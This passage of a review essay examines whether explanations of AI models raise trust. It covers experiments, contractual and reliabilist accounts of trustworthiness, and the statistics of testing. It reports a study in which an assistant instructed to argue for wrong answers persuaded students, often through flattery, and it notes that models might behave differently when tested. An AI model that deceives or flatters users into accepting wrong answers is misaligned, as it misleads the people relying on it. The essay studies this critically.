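Truss and colleagues then estimated how much of the increase in trust came through understanding. The text raised people's rating of their own understanding by 0.351 points on average, and each extra point of understanding was associated with 0.682 points more trust. Multiplying the two gives 0.239 points of the total 0.255-point increase in trust. The remaining 0.016 points, which cover every other route, are too few to distinguish from zero.

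The researchers varied only the text, so the results do not establish that people trusted the models more because they understood them better. Anything that gave people a better general impression of a model could have raised both ratings. The researchers also did not test what the participants had understood, and they acknowledge that a logical-sounding text could create an "illusion" of understanding.

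The texts also did more than explain, because the language model was instructed to end with how the chart helps real users and to include any relevant improvements in accuracy. The text about circuit boards therefore ended with the statement that such charts had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. This evidence about performance could increase a reader's trust even if they understood nothing else in the text.

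A second experiment found a smaller increase in trust. Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, asked 213 people to soft-boil eggs with a simulated cooking machine. An AI system recommended slightly wrong settings, which the participants had to correct. They cooked three eggs with the recommendations alone, then three more with an added explanation of which settings to change and within what range. Each participant got the explanation as a bar chart, a list of rules or a short text, and the format made no significant difference to trust.

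The trust score was the sum of 19 ratings, each from 1 to 5. It rose from 58.6 to 61.2, or about 0.14 points per rating. Everyone had the explanations second, so practice may account for some of the rise. The explanations were also good advice, and the share of perfect eggs rose from 29% to 54%. People may have trusted the system more because it helped them succeed, whether or not they cared about its reasons.

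### Experiments in which trust did not rise, or fell

In *How Much Information?* (2016), Kizilcec studied 103 learners who had graded one another's essays in an online course. An algorithm adjusted the grades to correct for harsh, lenient or unreliable graders. Kizilcec randomly assigned the learners to three groups. The first saw only their final grade, the second also read a short explanation of the adjustment, and the third saw all of this plus the original grades and how the algorithm had changed them. Everyone then rated the grading system, and Kizilcec combined the ratings into a trust score from 0 to 6.

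The amount of information made no significant difference overall. It seemed to matter only to learners whose grade was more than two points below the one they had given themselves.

| What the learners saw | Average trust, grade lower than expected | Average trust, grade about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| The grade | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| The grade and an explanation of the procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| The grade, the explanation and the original grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

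Kizilcec had predicted that an explanation would help disappointed learners and that more detail would undo the benefit. The prediction came from an incident in a university class, where some students were upset about having a harsher grader than others. They calmed down when the instructor promised a statistical correction, but became upset again when they saw the original and corrected grades. Kizilcec interpreted this to mean that people can accept a bad result from a procedure they consider fair, and that the extra figures either confused the students or drew their attention back to the result.

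The evidence for this pattern is fairly weak. The three groups had 30 to 39 members each, and the table splits each group in two. The gap between disappointed and satisfied learners closed in the middle row partly because satisfied learners reported less trust there, though that difference may be due to chance. One of the four ratings in the trust score was how well people felt they understood the grading, so an explanation could raise the score without making anyone more trusting.

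Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, found no increase in trust from explanations. Their participants labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then labelled the same tweets again with a classifier's answers beside them. The three classifiers used were right about 97%, 76% and 3% of tweets, and the worst had been trained on reversed labels. Some participants saw only the answers. Others also saw four highlighted words in each tweet, which were either the words that had most influenced the classifier or words picked at random. The 286 people whose answers were valid then filled in the same 19-item questionnaire that Chakraborty and colleagues later used.

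| Classifier's accuracy | No explanation | Influential words | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The figures are average trust on a scale from 1 to 5. Accuracy made the biggest difference, about one point between the best and the worst classifier. Explanations never raised trust. For the best classifier, even faithful explanations lowered it by 0.3 points, twice as much as explanations raised it in the egg experiment.

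Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people expect an algorithm to reason as they do. The words that influenced the classifier did so because of statistical patterns, and many of them may have looked like odd reasons for calling a tweet offensive. If so, participants judged the reasons against their own knowledge, as the hypothesis supposes, and found them unconvincing. Unlike the students in the husky experiment, who were right to lose trust, these participants lost some of their trust in a classifier that was nearly always correct.

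Papenmeier and colleagues mention a 1978 experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, which found that people comply with a small request more often if it comes with a reason, even one that adds no information. If explanations of models worked that way, the random words would have raised trust, but they didn't.

### Felt understanding and reported trust

These experiments have conflicting results, but in all of them people reported more trust when they felt they understood more. Explanations raised ratings of both trust and understanding in the studies by Truss and colleagues and by Chakraborty and colleagues. In Kizilcec's study, learners felt they understood the grading better with the short explanation than with the extra figures. Highlighting words did not help people feel they understood the best tweet classifier. Their average rating for understanding was 4.1 without highlights, 3.9 with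 influential words highlighted and 3.7 with random words highlighted. An older study of an art recommender, which Papenmeier and colleagues cite, also found that trust correlated with perceived understanding, but found no evidence that transparency itself increased trust.

So the hypothesis may hold only for explanations that make people feel better informed. That would explain much of the disagreement between the studies, though none of them tested it by varying only how well people felt they understood.

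People's reported trust can also differ from their behavior. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) reviews complaints about trust questionnaires, including that they are unreliable and that people misread the items. In the tweet experiment, people who saw the influential words for the best classifier reported less trust than people who saw no explanation. Yet they switched from a correct label to the classifier's wrong one in 36% of the cases where they could have, compared with 6% for people who saw no explanation. Papenmeier and colleagues treat this result with caution because the classifier was so accurate that each person had only about one chance to make this switch.

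### Why an explanation may fail to raise trust

Kästner and colleagues give three reasons:

- The person already trusts the system completely, so no explanation can increase their trust.
- The explanation reveals a problem with the system.
- The person can't understand the explanation, or can't use it to judge the system.

The husky experiment is a clear case of an explanation revealing a problem. Difficulty in understanding fits Kizilcec's result for the learners who saw the most figures. It also fits Truss and colleagues' finding that the texts helped most among people who seldom used XAI tools and so presumably had the most trouble with the charts. Complete trust at the outset can't explain the result for the best tweet classifier, where trust started at an average of only 3.0 out of 5 and then fell. Kästner and colleagues offer the three reasons as plausible explanations for researchers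 to test.

A defender of the hypothesis can accept all three and still argue that the right explanation, given to the right user, will build trust. Ribeiro and colleagues claimed a benefit only for explanations that are "faithful and intelligible". Kästner and colleagues reject the hypothesis as a general rule but strongly suspect that some explanations raise trust in the right contexts.

Recent experiments give this reply some support. *Trust Me on This* (2026) tested explanations of answers from systems that retrieve documents before responding. Naming the sources increased trust more than any other kind of explanation, but only for factual or technical questions, and people mostly ignored the sources on subjective ones. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* compared explanations of how the inputs would have to change to change the output. Explanations that gave a range of values significantly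 increased reliance, while those that gave a single value did not. This effect disappeared when the researchers hid important features from the participants.

Defenders of this view could use the reply to excuse any result. If trust doesn't rise, they can say that the explanation or the user was the wrong one. To make their claim testable, they have to say in advance which explanation will raise which users' trust, as Kizilcec did for learners with disappointing grades.

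Even if a prediction of that kind succeeded, the extra trust might not be deserved. In *Trust Me on This*, people's trust did not always match the quality of the answers. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) found that common kinds of language-model explanation made people more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it was right.

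## The view that trust should follow trustworthiness

People who hold that trust should follow trustworthiness consider an explanation a failure if it makes users more willing to accept right and wrong answers alike, and a success if it leads them to distrust a bad model.

### Trust in a contract

Jacovi and colleagues argue that people can trust a model only if they depend on it and recognise the risk of doing so. A loan officer who uses a credit-scoring model, for example, has to realise that a wrong score could lose the bank money. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness.

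Jacovi and colleagues then ask what people trust a model to do. The usual answer is "to be correct", and they argue that this kind of trust depends on whether the user can tell which cases the model gets right, not on its overall accuracy. Suppose a model predicts whether applicants will repay a loan. It is right about 90% of applicants with a salary and 10% of the self-employed, and the two groups are the same size, so its overall accuracy is 50%, no better than a coin toss. Once an explanation reveals this pattern, the loan officer can use the model for salaried applicants and ignore it for the rest.

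Jacovi and colleagues use "contract" to mean any behaviour that a user counts on, and correctness is only one example. A user trusts a model to keep a contract when they believe it can and accept being vulnerable to what it does. That trust is warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it.

Jacovi and colleagues suggest drawing contracts from the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, which cover areas such as privacy, robustness and non-discrimination. Each contract needs its own evidence. A test showing that a model is equally accurate for two racial groups supports trust that it does not discriminate, but is not evidence that it protects people's data.

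Distrust has the same structure as trust. A person distrusts a model if they believe it can't keep the contract and therefore refuse to depend on it, and the distrust is warranted if the model's failings cause it. Someone who has never heard of the model lacks trust in it but doesn't distrust it. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* treats trust and distrust as separate dimensions, so that a person can have a lot of both, although the survey reports that few researchers have tested this. The two can coexist when they concern different contracts. For example, a doctor may trust a model with common skin conditions and distrust it with rare ones, and both attitudes may be warranted.

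### Changing the model to see whether trust changes

Trust in a model is warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it. To test for this, Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring people's trust in a model, making the model better or worse, and then measuring trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted.

Suppose a model predicts from photographs which moles are cancerous. Version A is right about 90 moles in 100. Engineers damage a copy, version B, so that it is right about only 60, but leave the screens, wording and speed unchanged. Three doctors use version A for a month and then version B for a month, without knowing about the switch. At the end of each month they rate their trust in the model from 0 to 100. The ratings here are invented.

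| What the doctor goes by | Trust in version A | Trust in version B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory results for the moles | 80 | 45 | −35 |
| The professional look of the screens | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Some of each | 80 | 65 | −15 |

After the first month, a questionnaire could not tell these three doctors apart, because they all trust a good model to the same degree. The second month shows that the doctor who judges by the look of the screens would have trusted almost any model that came with them.

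The test also has to specify the contract, meaning what the model is trusted to do. A version C might still be right about 90 moles in 100 overall but, unlike version A, make most of its mistakes on dark skin. A doctor's trust that the model is usually right should then stay the same, but their trust that it works equally well for all patients should fall. A single question about "trust in the system" would not separate these two kinds of trust.

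Researchers can use the same design to judge an explanation. If explanations raise average trust from 70 to 80 for both version A and version B, none of the increase is warranted, though researchers who tested only version A would have reported a success. If explanations leave trust in version A at 70 and lower it to 40 for version B, they have helped, even though average trust has gone down. The husky experiment did not allow this comparison because it had no good classifier.

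The test can't show how far trust should rise or fall. Accuracy and trust have no common unit, so nobody can say whether a 35-point fall in trust is the right response to 30 more mistakes per 100 moles.

### Experiments that come close to the test

Several researchers have compared better and worse systems, though not always with this test in mind. In the tweet experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues, participants trusted the worst classifier only about one point less than the best. They had little to judge the classifiers by except their own opinion of each tweet.

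In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people find out the right answers. In their first experiment, 123 students answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant based on the language model GPT-4.5. The researchers instructed the assistant to argue for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. After each conversation, the student learned the correct answer. In the fifth conversation, the assistant always argued against the student's own answer, which was wrong for about half of the students.

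| The assistant's record in the first four conversations | Students it won over in the fifth |
|---|---|
| Always right | 95% |
| Right half the time | 80% |
| Always wrong | 61% |

Students' reliance on the assistant followed its record only loosely. They had been unsure about the fifth question, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. More than that switched even when the assistant had been wrong on all four earlier questions. Asked how likely they would be to follow the assistant's advice in a real situation, students gave the always-right assistant an average of 4.1 out of 7 and the always-wrong one 2.5.

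In later experiments, some students were not told the correct answers, and for them a better record no longer made the assistant more persuasive. Jones and colleagues report that, across the experiments, the consistently wrong assistant persuaded students without feedback 48% of the time and the consistently right one 38%. By the intervention test, hardly any of this reliance was warranted. However, the always-wrong assistant was an unusual bad system, because it was a capable model instructed to mislead. The students also had little to lose, so Jacovi and colleagues might not count their attitude as trust.

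A medical study had similar results. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the UK a skin-cancer model's predictions for 15 moles and similar marks. Each prediction came with a reliability score and an image highlighting the influential areas. Each participant saw one of five sets of cases, and the model did better on some sets than on others. Participants did not see the true diagnoses. The set they saw accounted for about 6% of the variation in their trust in individual predictions, but only 0.2% of the variation in their trust in the whole system. Their trust did not become better calibrated as they saw more cases.

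Ventura and colleagues also varied the introduction, in which some participants learned that slightly rotating or blurring a photograph could greatly change the prediction. These participants rated individual predictions differently from people who had seen no examples, but once the researchers adjusted for group differences, such as a general tendency to trust AI, the warning had no clear effect on trust in the system. Participants also may not have had trust in mind when they rated it, since their ratings of trust in a prediction and of its trustworthiness were almost identical (a correlation of 0.93), and both were close to their guesses about its accuracy.

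### Three uses for an explanation

Jacovi and colleagues rewrite the claim that explanations are for trust as three separate aims, each tied to a stated contract.

- Explanations can make a model more trustworthy. The loan model that is right half the time can't keep a contract to show users which of its predictions are sound. With an explanation that reveals the difference between salaried and self-employed applicants, it can.
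- They can increase trust in a model that is already trustworthy, by giving users easier access to the signs that it will keep the contract.
- They can increase distrust in a model that is not trustworthy, by giving users the signs that it won't.

An explanation can give a user warranted trust in a model based on its reasoning only if the user understands how the model actually reached its output and that process matches the user's idea of good reasoning. Someone who believes that the number of commas in a text is irrelevant to its meaning has grounds to distrust a model that counts commas. A patient who doesn't know how doctors recognise skin cancer has nothing to compare the model's reasoning with, so even a decision tree small enough to read would not help. An unfaithful explanation also fails, because the user then judges reasoning that the model did not use.

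People can also come to trust a model because of its track record, its test results or an expert's opinion. Jacovi and colleagues consider these equally legitimate causes of trust. They single out explanation only because it seems to be the one way ordinary users can base their trust on the model's reasoning.

### Trustworthy to whom

Kästner and colleagues instead define a system as trustworthy to a person in a given context if and only if it works properly in that context and the person would be justified in believing that it does. The person need not actually believe it. For example, if a man has good reason to think a reliable navigation system works but refuses to use it because he doesn't trust it, the system is still trustworthy to him.

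On this definition, the same system can be trustworthy to one person and not to another. Kästner and colleagues give the example of a new system for detecting cancer. The engineer who built it understands it in detail and would be justified in believing it works. Her friend, an oncologist, knows nothing about its workings, so it is not trustworthy to him, even though he would be the one using it on patients. For Jacovi and colleagues, the system would be equally trustworthy for both people, because its ability to keep its contract is the same.

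By Kästner and colleagues' definition, the engineer could make the system trustworthy to the oncologist without changing its code, by giving him good reasons to believe that it works. An accurate explanation could be one such reason. Kästner and colleagues stress that this is a theoretical point. Psychologists can test whether an explanation makes the oncologist feel confident, but whether his confidence would be justified depends on what counts as a good reason. Experiments in which trust stayed the same or fell therefore don't count against this use of explanations, but such experiments can't support it either. Kästner and colleagues also leave open which explanations provide enough justification.

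They also argue that designers should put trustworthiness before trust, for three reasons.

The practical reason for focusing on trustworthiness is that designers have more control over it than over trust. They can make a system work properly and supply evidence that it does. Trust also depends on advertising, a person's earlier experiences and what their friends think of the technology, most of which designers can't control.

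The moral reason is that an untrustworthy system leads to a bad result whether or not people trust it. Either they stop trusting it and the effort is wasted, or they trust it by mistake. Kästner and colleagues give the example of a racially biased system that assesses defendants in court, which will do more harm than a fair one whatever the judge thinks of it. The argument is strongest where an institution uses a system regardless of how people feel about it. It is weaker where use is voluntary, because a trustworthy system does no good if everyone avoids it.

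The third reason is that trust is more sustainable when the system deserves it. If marketing persuades people to trust a bad system, the system's failures will eventually destroy that trust, whereas trust in a good system can grow over time. This assumes that people notice the failures. Jones and colleagues' participants noticed them when they learned the correct answers, but without that feedback they kept following an assistant that was always wrong. So the argument is stronger for a navigation system, whose users can tell when they have reached the wrong place, than for a model that advises on questions whose answers users may never learn.

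### How people judge trustworthiness from cues

Neither definition explains how a person finds out whether a system is trustworthy. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, try to explain this with the Trustworthiness Assessment Model, which they adapt from psychologists' work on how people judge one another. People can't directly observe that a stranger is an extravert, but they infer it from cues such as colourful clothes and a lot of talking. Users likewise have to infer a system's trustworthiness from cues such as test results, a company's logo, a visible error or an explanation.

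The inference is accurate only if four conditions hold.

| Condition | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The cue is relevant. | A humanlike manner makes people trust a system more, but designers can give one to any system, good or bad. |
| The cue is available. | The quality of the training data matters, but users may have no access to it. |
| The user detects it. | The developer describes the data on a page behind a link that few people notice. |
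| The user interprets and weighs it correctly. | People without expertise often give more weight to a few experiences of their own than to large-scale tests. |

Correct answers were a relevant cue in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, and when the researchers withheld those answers, people had to use something else. The conversations were a poor substitute, since flattery was the tactic most closely associated with persuading people. Ventura and colleagues' participants also lacked the true diagnoses.

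People also use different cues depending on what they are judging. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) asked code reviewers what influences their initial trust in a proposed change. For changes written by a person, they looked mainly at the author's track record and experience. For changes written by AI, they relied on fewer cues and paid more attention to the prompter's expertise and to whether someone was accountable for the result. But a cue that people notice doesn't always affect their wider judgement. In an experiment with 270 Reddit users, *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) varied whether an assistant displayed one function or three, with or without a short rationale. People who saw three functions recognised that the assistant could do more, but neither the extra functions nor the rationale reliably made people think it more intelligent or more trustworthy.

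Schlicker and colleagues agree with Kästner and colleagues that trustworthiness depends on the person, and add that people have different standards. A model with 85% accuracy may be good enough for a novice who would do worse alone, but not for an expert who wants 95%. A model may also be less accurate for one person than for another with the same standard. A model that detects melanoma with 95% accuracy on light skin and 80% on dark skin meets a 90% standard only for patients with light skin.

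These differences cause trouble when people rely on someone else's assessment, as most users must, because a certificate depends on its issuer's standards. One person may think that a fair system treats everyone equally, and another that it gives more to those who contribute more. Both could see a "trustworthy AI" label and wrongly assume that the system is fair in their own sense. Schlicker and colleagues recommend that such labels include a summary of the standards behind them. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) proposes separate scores for performance, bias and robustness, transparency, safety and security, and usability.

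In the model from Schlicker and colleagues, a justified judgement can also be wrong. A user may find every available cue, interpret each one sensibly and still trust a system that fails, because none of the cues pointed to the fault. The remedy in that case is to provide better cues, since training the user would not help. Schlicker and colleagues acknowledge that the model is hard to test, because people often can't say which cues they used or what their standards are.

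### Who writes the contract

Jacovi and colleagues want developers to state which contracts their models fulfill, so that users don't assume others. Mehrotra and colleagues go further and want developers to justify their choice of qualities and measures, explain how they combine them into a score, and acknowledge the perspective from which they judge. Both proposals rely on developers to report on their own models, and developers' interests may differ from users'.

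In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) describe a health insurer that uses a system's predictions of people's future illnesses to raise premiums or refuse cover. Independent agencies have certified that the system meets every requirement. Paaßen and colleagues argue that a customer may still be right to distrust it, for example because the insurer would profit from overestimating the risks, even if it doesn't do so.

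A defender of contractual trust could reply that the customer has a different contract in mind, that nobody will use the system against them, and that their distrust is warranted because the system can't guarantee this. But keeping that contract is up to the insurer. Jacovi and colleagues treat trust based on the people behind a model as trust between people, which their definition of warranted trust does not cover. Their account therefore has little to offer this customer, who mainly worries about the insurer.

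The customer also has no choice. Paaßen and colleagues borrow a distinction from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who says that a risk comes from a person's own decision and a danger comes from outside. The insurer takes a risk when it decides to use the system, but for the customer the system is a danger. Luhmann connects trust only with risk, so on his account it makes no sense to ask the customer to trust the system.

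Even when users agree with a contract, they may be unable to judge whether the model meets it. A doctor who receives laboratory results can check predictions one by one, but an applicant refused a loan sees only one decision and can't tell from it whether the model treats two groups alike. Fairness also has several formal measures, and Jacovi and colleagues point out that no model can satisfy all of them, so somebody has to decide which one the contract requires. The applicant then depends on someone who can run the model on many cases and compare the results to find out whether it meets that measure.

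## The view that tested reliability is enough

Lipton argues that if trust is simply confidence that a model will perform well, then people already have reason to trust an accurate enough model, and interpretability "would serve no purpose". Lipton goes on to consider other meanings of trust, but several philosophers and computer scientists think this argument is nearly right. They hold that people should trust a model because it has passed the right tests, whether or not anyone can understand how it works.

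Everyday practice gives this view some support. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, points out that doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Patients with a new pacemaker check their pulse by hand at first but come to trust the device over time. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a neural network that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. It has made more than 200 million predictions, and comparisons with data indicate that a high proportion of them are very accurate. Beisbart thinks this record justifies people in believing the next prediction, or at least in treating it as an excellent approximation.

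### Computational reliabilism

Reliabilist theories of knowledge count a belief as justified when it comes from a process that usually gets things right. People are justified in believing what they see in good light, for example, even if they know nothing about the retina. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply this idea to medical AI under the name computational reliabilism. They imagine a black box called dose-AI that calculates chemotherapy doses. Hospital staff are justified in believing that a given dose is right if dose-AI is reliable, meaning that its results are trustworthy most of the time.

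To judge whether a system is reliable, Durán and Jongsma use four indicators that Durán and Formanek had proposed for computer simulations:

- Verification and validation. Developers compare the system's outputs with known solutions and with experimental data.
- Robustness analysis. Researchers check whether a result reflects the core features of the model or is an artefact, for example of a poor simplification.
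- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.
- Expert knowledge. Specialists evaluate the system and its results, which matters especially in medicine, where experts often have the last word.

None of these requires anyone to look inside the model. Durán and Jongsma also argue that looking inside would not be enough to justify trusting it. Developers usually do this by building a second program that shows which variables produced the output, perhaps as a heatmap. A doctor may find the display convincing, but has no reason to believe it represents the model correctly unless someone has justified the second program too. If the second program is also opaque, trusting it raises the same problem as trusting the model.

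This argument works against post-hoc explanations that nobody has checked, but not against the directly readable models that Rudin and others want hospitals to use instead, such as the additive pneumonia model. A reliabilist could also test the second program in the same way as the first, and then treat its explanations as evidence. Durán and Jongsma move towards this by adding transparency to their list of indicators. They call it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism does not require transparency.

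Some who hold this view are more cautious about acting on a reliable result than about believing it. Suppose a system correctly warns that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, for safety. Others would wait for the first symptoms, also for safety, because antibiotics have side effects and many of these babies will never develop the infection. The doctors are justified in believing the warning, but the system's reliability does not determine which course they should take.

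Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, objects that computational reliabilism is too vague to use. The formal definition requires only that a reliable system be more likely to give trustworthy results than an unreliable one that got lucky. Grote points out that if the previous model was poor, a slightly better one would count as reliable. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Response to our reviewers*, had already replied to other critics that the list of indicators is open to additions, and that systems earn different degrees of trust depending on how they do on each. That makes the theory more flexible, but a hospital still has no way to work out how reliable a system must be.

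Durán has since made the theory more demanding. *Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) sorts the indicators into three types: technical performance, sound scientific practice in building the system, and scrutiny by the communities that have to accept or reject its results. Strong technical performance alone is not enough. In 2016, the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It was about 95% accurate, but Durán regards it as unreliable. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) argues that the accuracy came almost entirely from matching facial traits between the training and test photographs, and that nothing in the system drew on what is known about the social, economic or psychological sources of crime. So the leading reliabilist about algorithms does not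 accept that accuracy is sufficient for trust, though he does reject the idea that people must see inside a system to find out whether it is reliable.

### Interpretability as one means among others

In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) doubts that there is a black box problem, or at least that it is as important as people think. She argues that "interpretability" and related terms have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can say whether a given technical feature makes an algorithm interpretable. She also argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. There may be other ways to achieve those goals, which researchers overlook when they treat the lack of an interpretation as the problem itself.

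An employer who worries that a hiring model discriminates against women could run the model on pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. The employer could also compare the model's recommendations for men and women over a year. Neither check involves interpreting the model, and both answer the employer's question more directly than a list of influential features would.

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, find it compelling that other solutions exist, but reply that this is no reason to stop trying to define interpretability. Many researchers believe that more accurate models are harder to explain, and that people can't assess the trustworthiness of a model they can't explain. The paper points out that these beliefs together imply that the more accurate a model is, the less anyone can tell whether it is trustworthy, although accuracy should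 presumably count in its favour.

Krishnan's argument has less force where people want the reasons themselves. Shen notes that US law requires creditors who refuse someone credit to identify the main factors behind the score. A lender can't meet that requirement by proving that its model is accurate.

### Running the model instead of reading it

Shen makes the boldest claim for testing, which is that being able to run a model at will is both necessary and sufficient for trust in it, while interpretability is neither. He takes over the idea of a contract from Jacovi and colleagues and makes it more formal. The question for a user is how likely the model is to keep the contract, given the evidence:

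$$P\bigl(S(f, T, D) = 1 \mid B\bigr)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $D$ is the range of cases it will be used on, and $T$ is the set of things to measure, such as accuracy or fairness. $S$ is 1 if the results satisfy the contract and 0 if they don't. $B$ stands for what Shen calls behaviour certificates, each of which pairs a piece of evidence about how the model behaves with a conclusion. A certificate can be a test on new patients, for example, or a mathematical proof that rotating an image can't change the output.

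On this view, testing is enough because whether a model keeps a contract depends only on what it does, and someone who can run it on any input can find out what it does. To argue that testing is also necessary, Shen compares machine learning with other fields. Programmers can trust a short program after reading it, but they test long ones, and regulators want trials of a new drug however good the theory behind it is. This argument supports a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title, because Shen concedes that inspection alone can be enough when the model and the contract are simple.

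The argument for sufficiency also has a gap. Running a model shows what it outputs, but a tester also needs the right answer to know whether the output is right. Shen recognises that testers often lack suitable data before a model is in use, and says they must then infer its behaviour from other evidence. In that situation, unlimited access to the model does not supply the missing data.

### What 3,000 clean tests show

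Suppose testers run a model on 3,000 cases, drawn independently and at random from the kind it will meet in use, and it fails on none of them. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^{3000}$. For a failure rate of 0.1% this comes to

$$0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05.$$

A model that fails once in 1,000 cases would get through 3,000 trials without a failure only about one time in 20, and a worse model would do so less often. If a model does get through, statisticians say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, $n$ trials without a failure put the rate below $3/n$ at that confidence level, so showing that a model fails less than once in a million cases would take three million trials without a failure.

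The calculation requires no knowledge of how the model works. It is equally valid for a decision tree and for a network with billions of parameters, and no explanation of either model could provide such a figure. But it does assume that the test cases are like the cases in use, and that the model behaves the same whether or not it is being tested.

Even then, the 0.1% limit applies only to the average over all cases. If only 30 of the 3,000 cases were patients with asthma, a test with no failures puts the failure rate for those patients below about 9.5%.

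The reliability figure can also stop being informative when the model is used somewhere else. A model might detect eye disease correctly except in badly lit photographs, where it always fails. If one photograph in 10,000 is badly lit at the hospital that tests it, the model has a 74% chance of passing all 3,000 trials. At a clinic where one photograph in five is badly lit, it will fail on one patient in five. Grote cites a 2020 case in which a model that detects diabetic eye disease had outperformed expert ophthalmologists during its development, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand made many images unusable for it.

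A failure rate does not show how bad the failures are. The philosopher Paul Humphreys, whose objection Durán sets out to answer, argues that a single terrible error can be enough to stop calling a system reliable, even if it barely changes the statistics. Durán's example is the Ariane 5 rocket, whose navigation software had worked on every flight of Ariane 4. About 37 seconds into Ariane 5's first flight, the horizontal velocity exceeded the largest number that part of the software could store, and the rocket veered off course and destroyed itself.

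Durán replies that people should first find out whether such an error was a random accident. If the system repeats the serious mistake when run again under similar conditions, the error is systematic, and some indicator of reliability must have been inadequate, incorrect or missing. Otherwise, they may continue to regard the system as reliable. By this test, nearly all of a trained model's serious mistakes would count as systematic, because the model normally gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. The reply is also more useful after a disaster than before one. Ariane's engineers could have found the fault by checking the software against the new rocket's flight path, but they would first have had to realise that the record from Ariane 4 no longer applied.

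### Whether better testing would have caught the asthma problem

The pneumonia project of the 1990s is the best-known case against relying on test results. More tests of the same kind would not have revealed the problem, because the test patients with asthma had also received intensive care. As Lipton says, using the model to decide who gets that care would have changed the treatment and invalidated the predictions.

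The philosopher Alex John London, whose 2019 article Grote discusses, wants developers to evaluate medical models as they would other treatments, preferably in randomised trials. A trial of the pneumonia model would have compared patients whose doctors used it with patients whose doctors did not, which would have measured the effect of acting on its predictions. The trial could have exposed the asthma problem, but only if doctors sent people with asthma home and those patients got worse. Because people with asthma were a minority of the patients, the average result might even have looked good.

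Anyone able to run the neural networks could have tested them more safely by taking real patients' records, changing only the entry for asthma, and watching the predicted risk fall. They could have done the same for chronic lung disease, chest pain, pregnancy and every other feature, and a doctor reading the results would have had a good chance of spotting the dangerous ones. Shen considers this ordinary black-box testing. It is also very close to the first two steps of LIME, which vary the input and record the output, so there is no sharp line between testing a model and explaining it.

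Changing one feature at a time works well when there are few features and each means something to a doctor. It could miss patterns that depend on several features together, and it is much less useful for images, because a single pixel means nothing to a doctor. Grote describes a 2021 study of neural networks that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy, though many relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. The team behind a model that predicts kidney injury tried a test similar to the one-feature test, setting the weights of individual variables to zero. Grote considers this a useful check but no guarantee, because the model had so many variables and medical knowledge is too incomplete for anyone to tell which relationships are spurious.

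A reliabilist can add that someone could have found the problem without running the model, by thinking carefully about how the records came about. The hospitals wanted to know how likely patients were to die without intensive care, but the records showed who had died after whatever care they received. The point is fair, but it is easier to make in hindsight. The researchers actually discovered the problem by reading a rule in another model.

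Shen accepts that interpretability is especially good for finding faults, because it can reveal them without any test data and before anyone has said exactly what the model is supposed to do. His example is an image classifier that recognises chocolate sauce by the presence of spoons. Once people know this, they can predict that it will miss sauce without a spoon. Shen thinks that finding good reasons helps much less than finding bad ones, since a model that seems to reason sensibly may still perform badly and people would have to test it anyway. Similarly, in the pneumonia case, reading the rule gave doctors grounds to distrust the model, but a list of sensible rules would not have shown that the model was safe.

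### Whether models face a double standard

Defenders of testing often say that critics ask more of machines than of people. Lipton observes that human beings have none of the three kinds of transparency. Nobody can trace a radiologist's diagnosis through the brain, and hospitals hire radiologists based on their training and past performance. Durán and Jongsma cite Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that medical AI need not be more transparent than human decision-makers and that nobody can effectively inspect human decisions. Durán and Jongsma add that doctors are responsible for how they use MRI scanners, even though they can't fully explain how the scanners work.

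London makes a similar comparison with drugs. According to Grote, London argues that doctors often learn that a treatment works long before anyone knows why, and that explanations based on incomplete knowledge are often misleading. On this view, doctors accept a drug with an unknown mechanism if trials have shown a benefit, so they should accept an opaque model on the same terms. American regulators already treat medical machine-learning models as devices, in a similar category to ultrasound and X-ray equipment.

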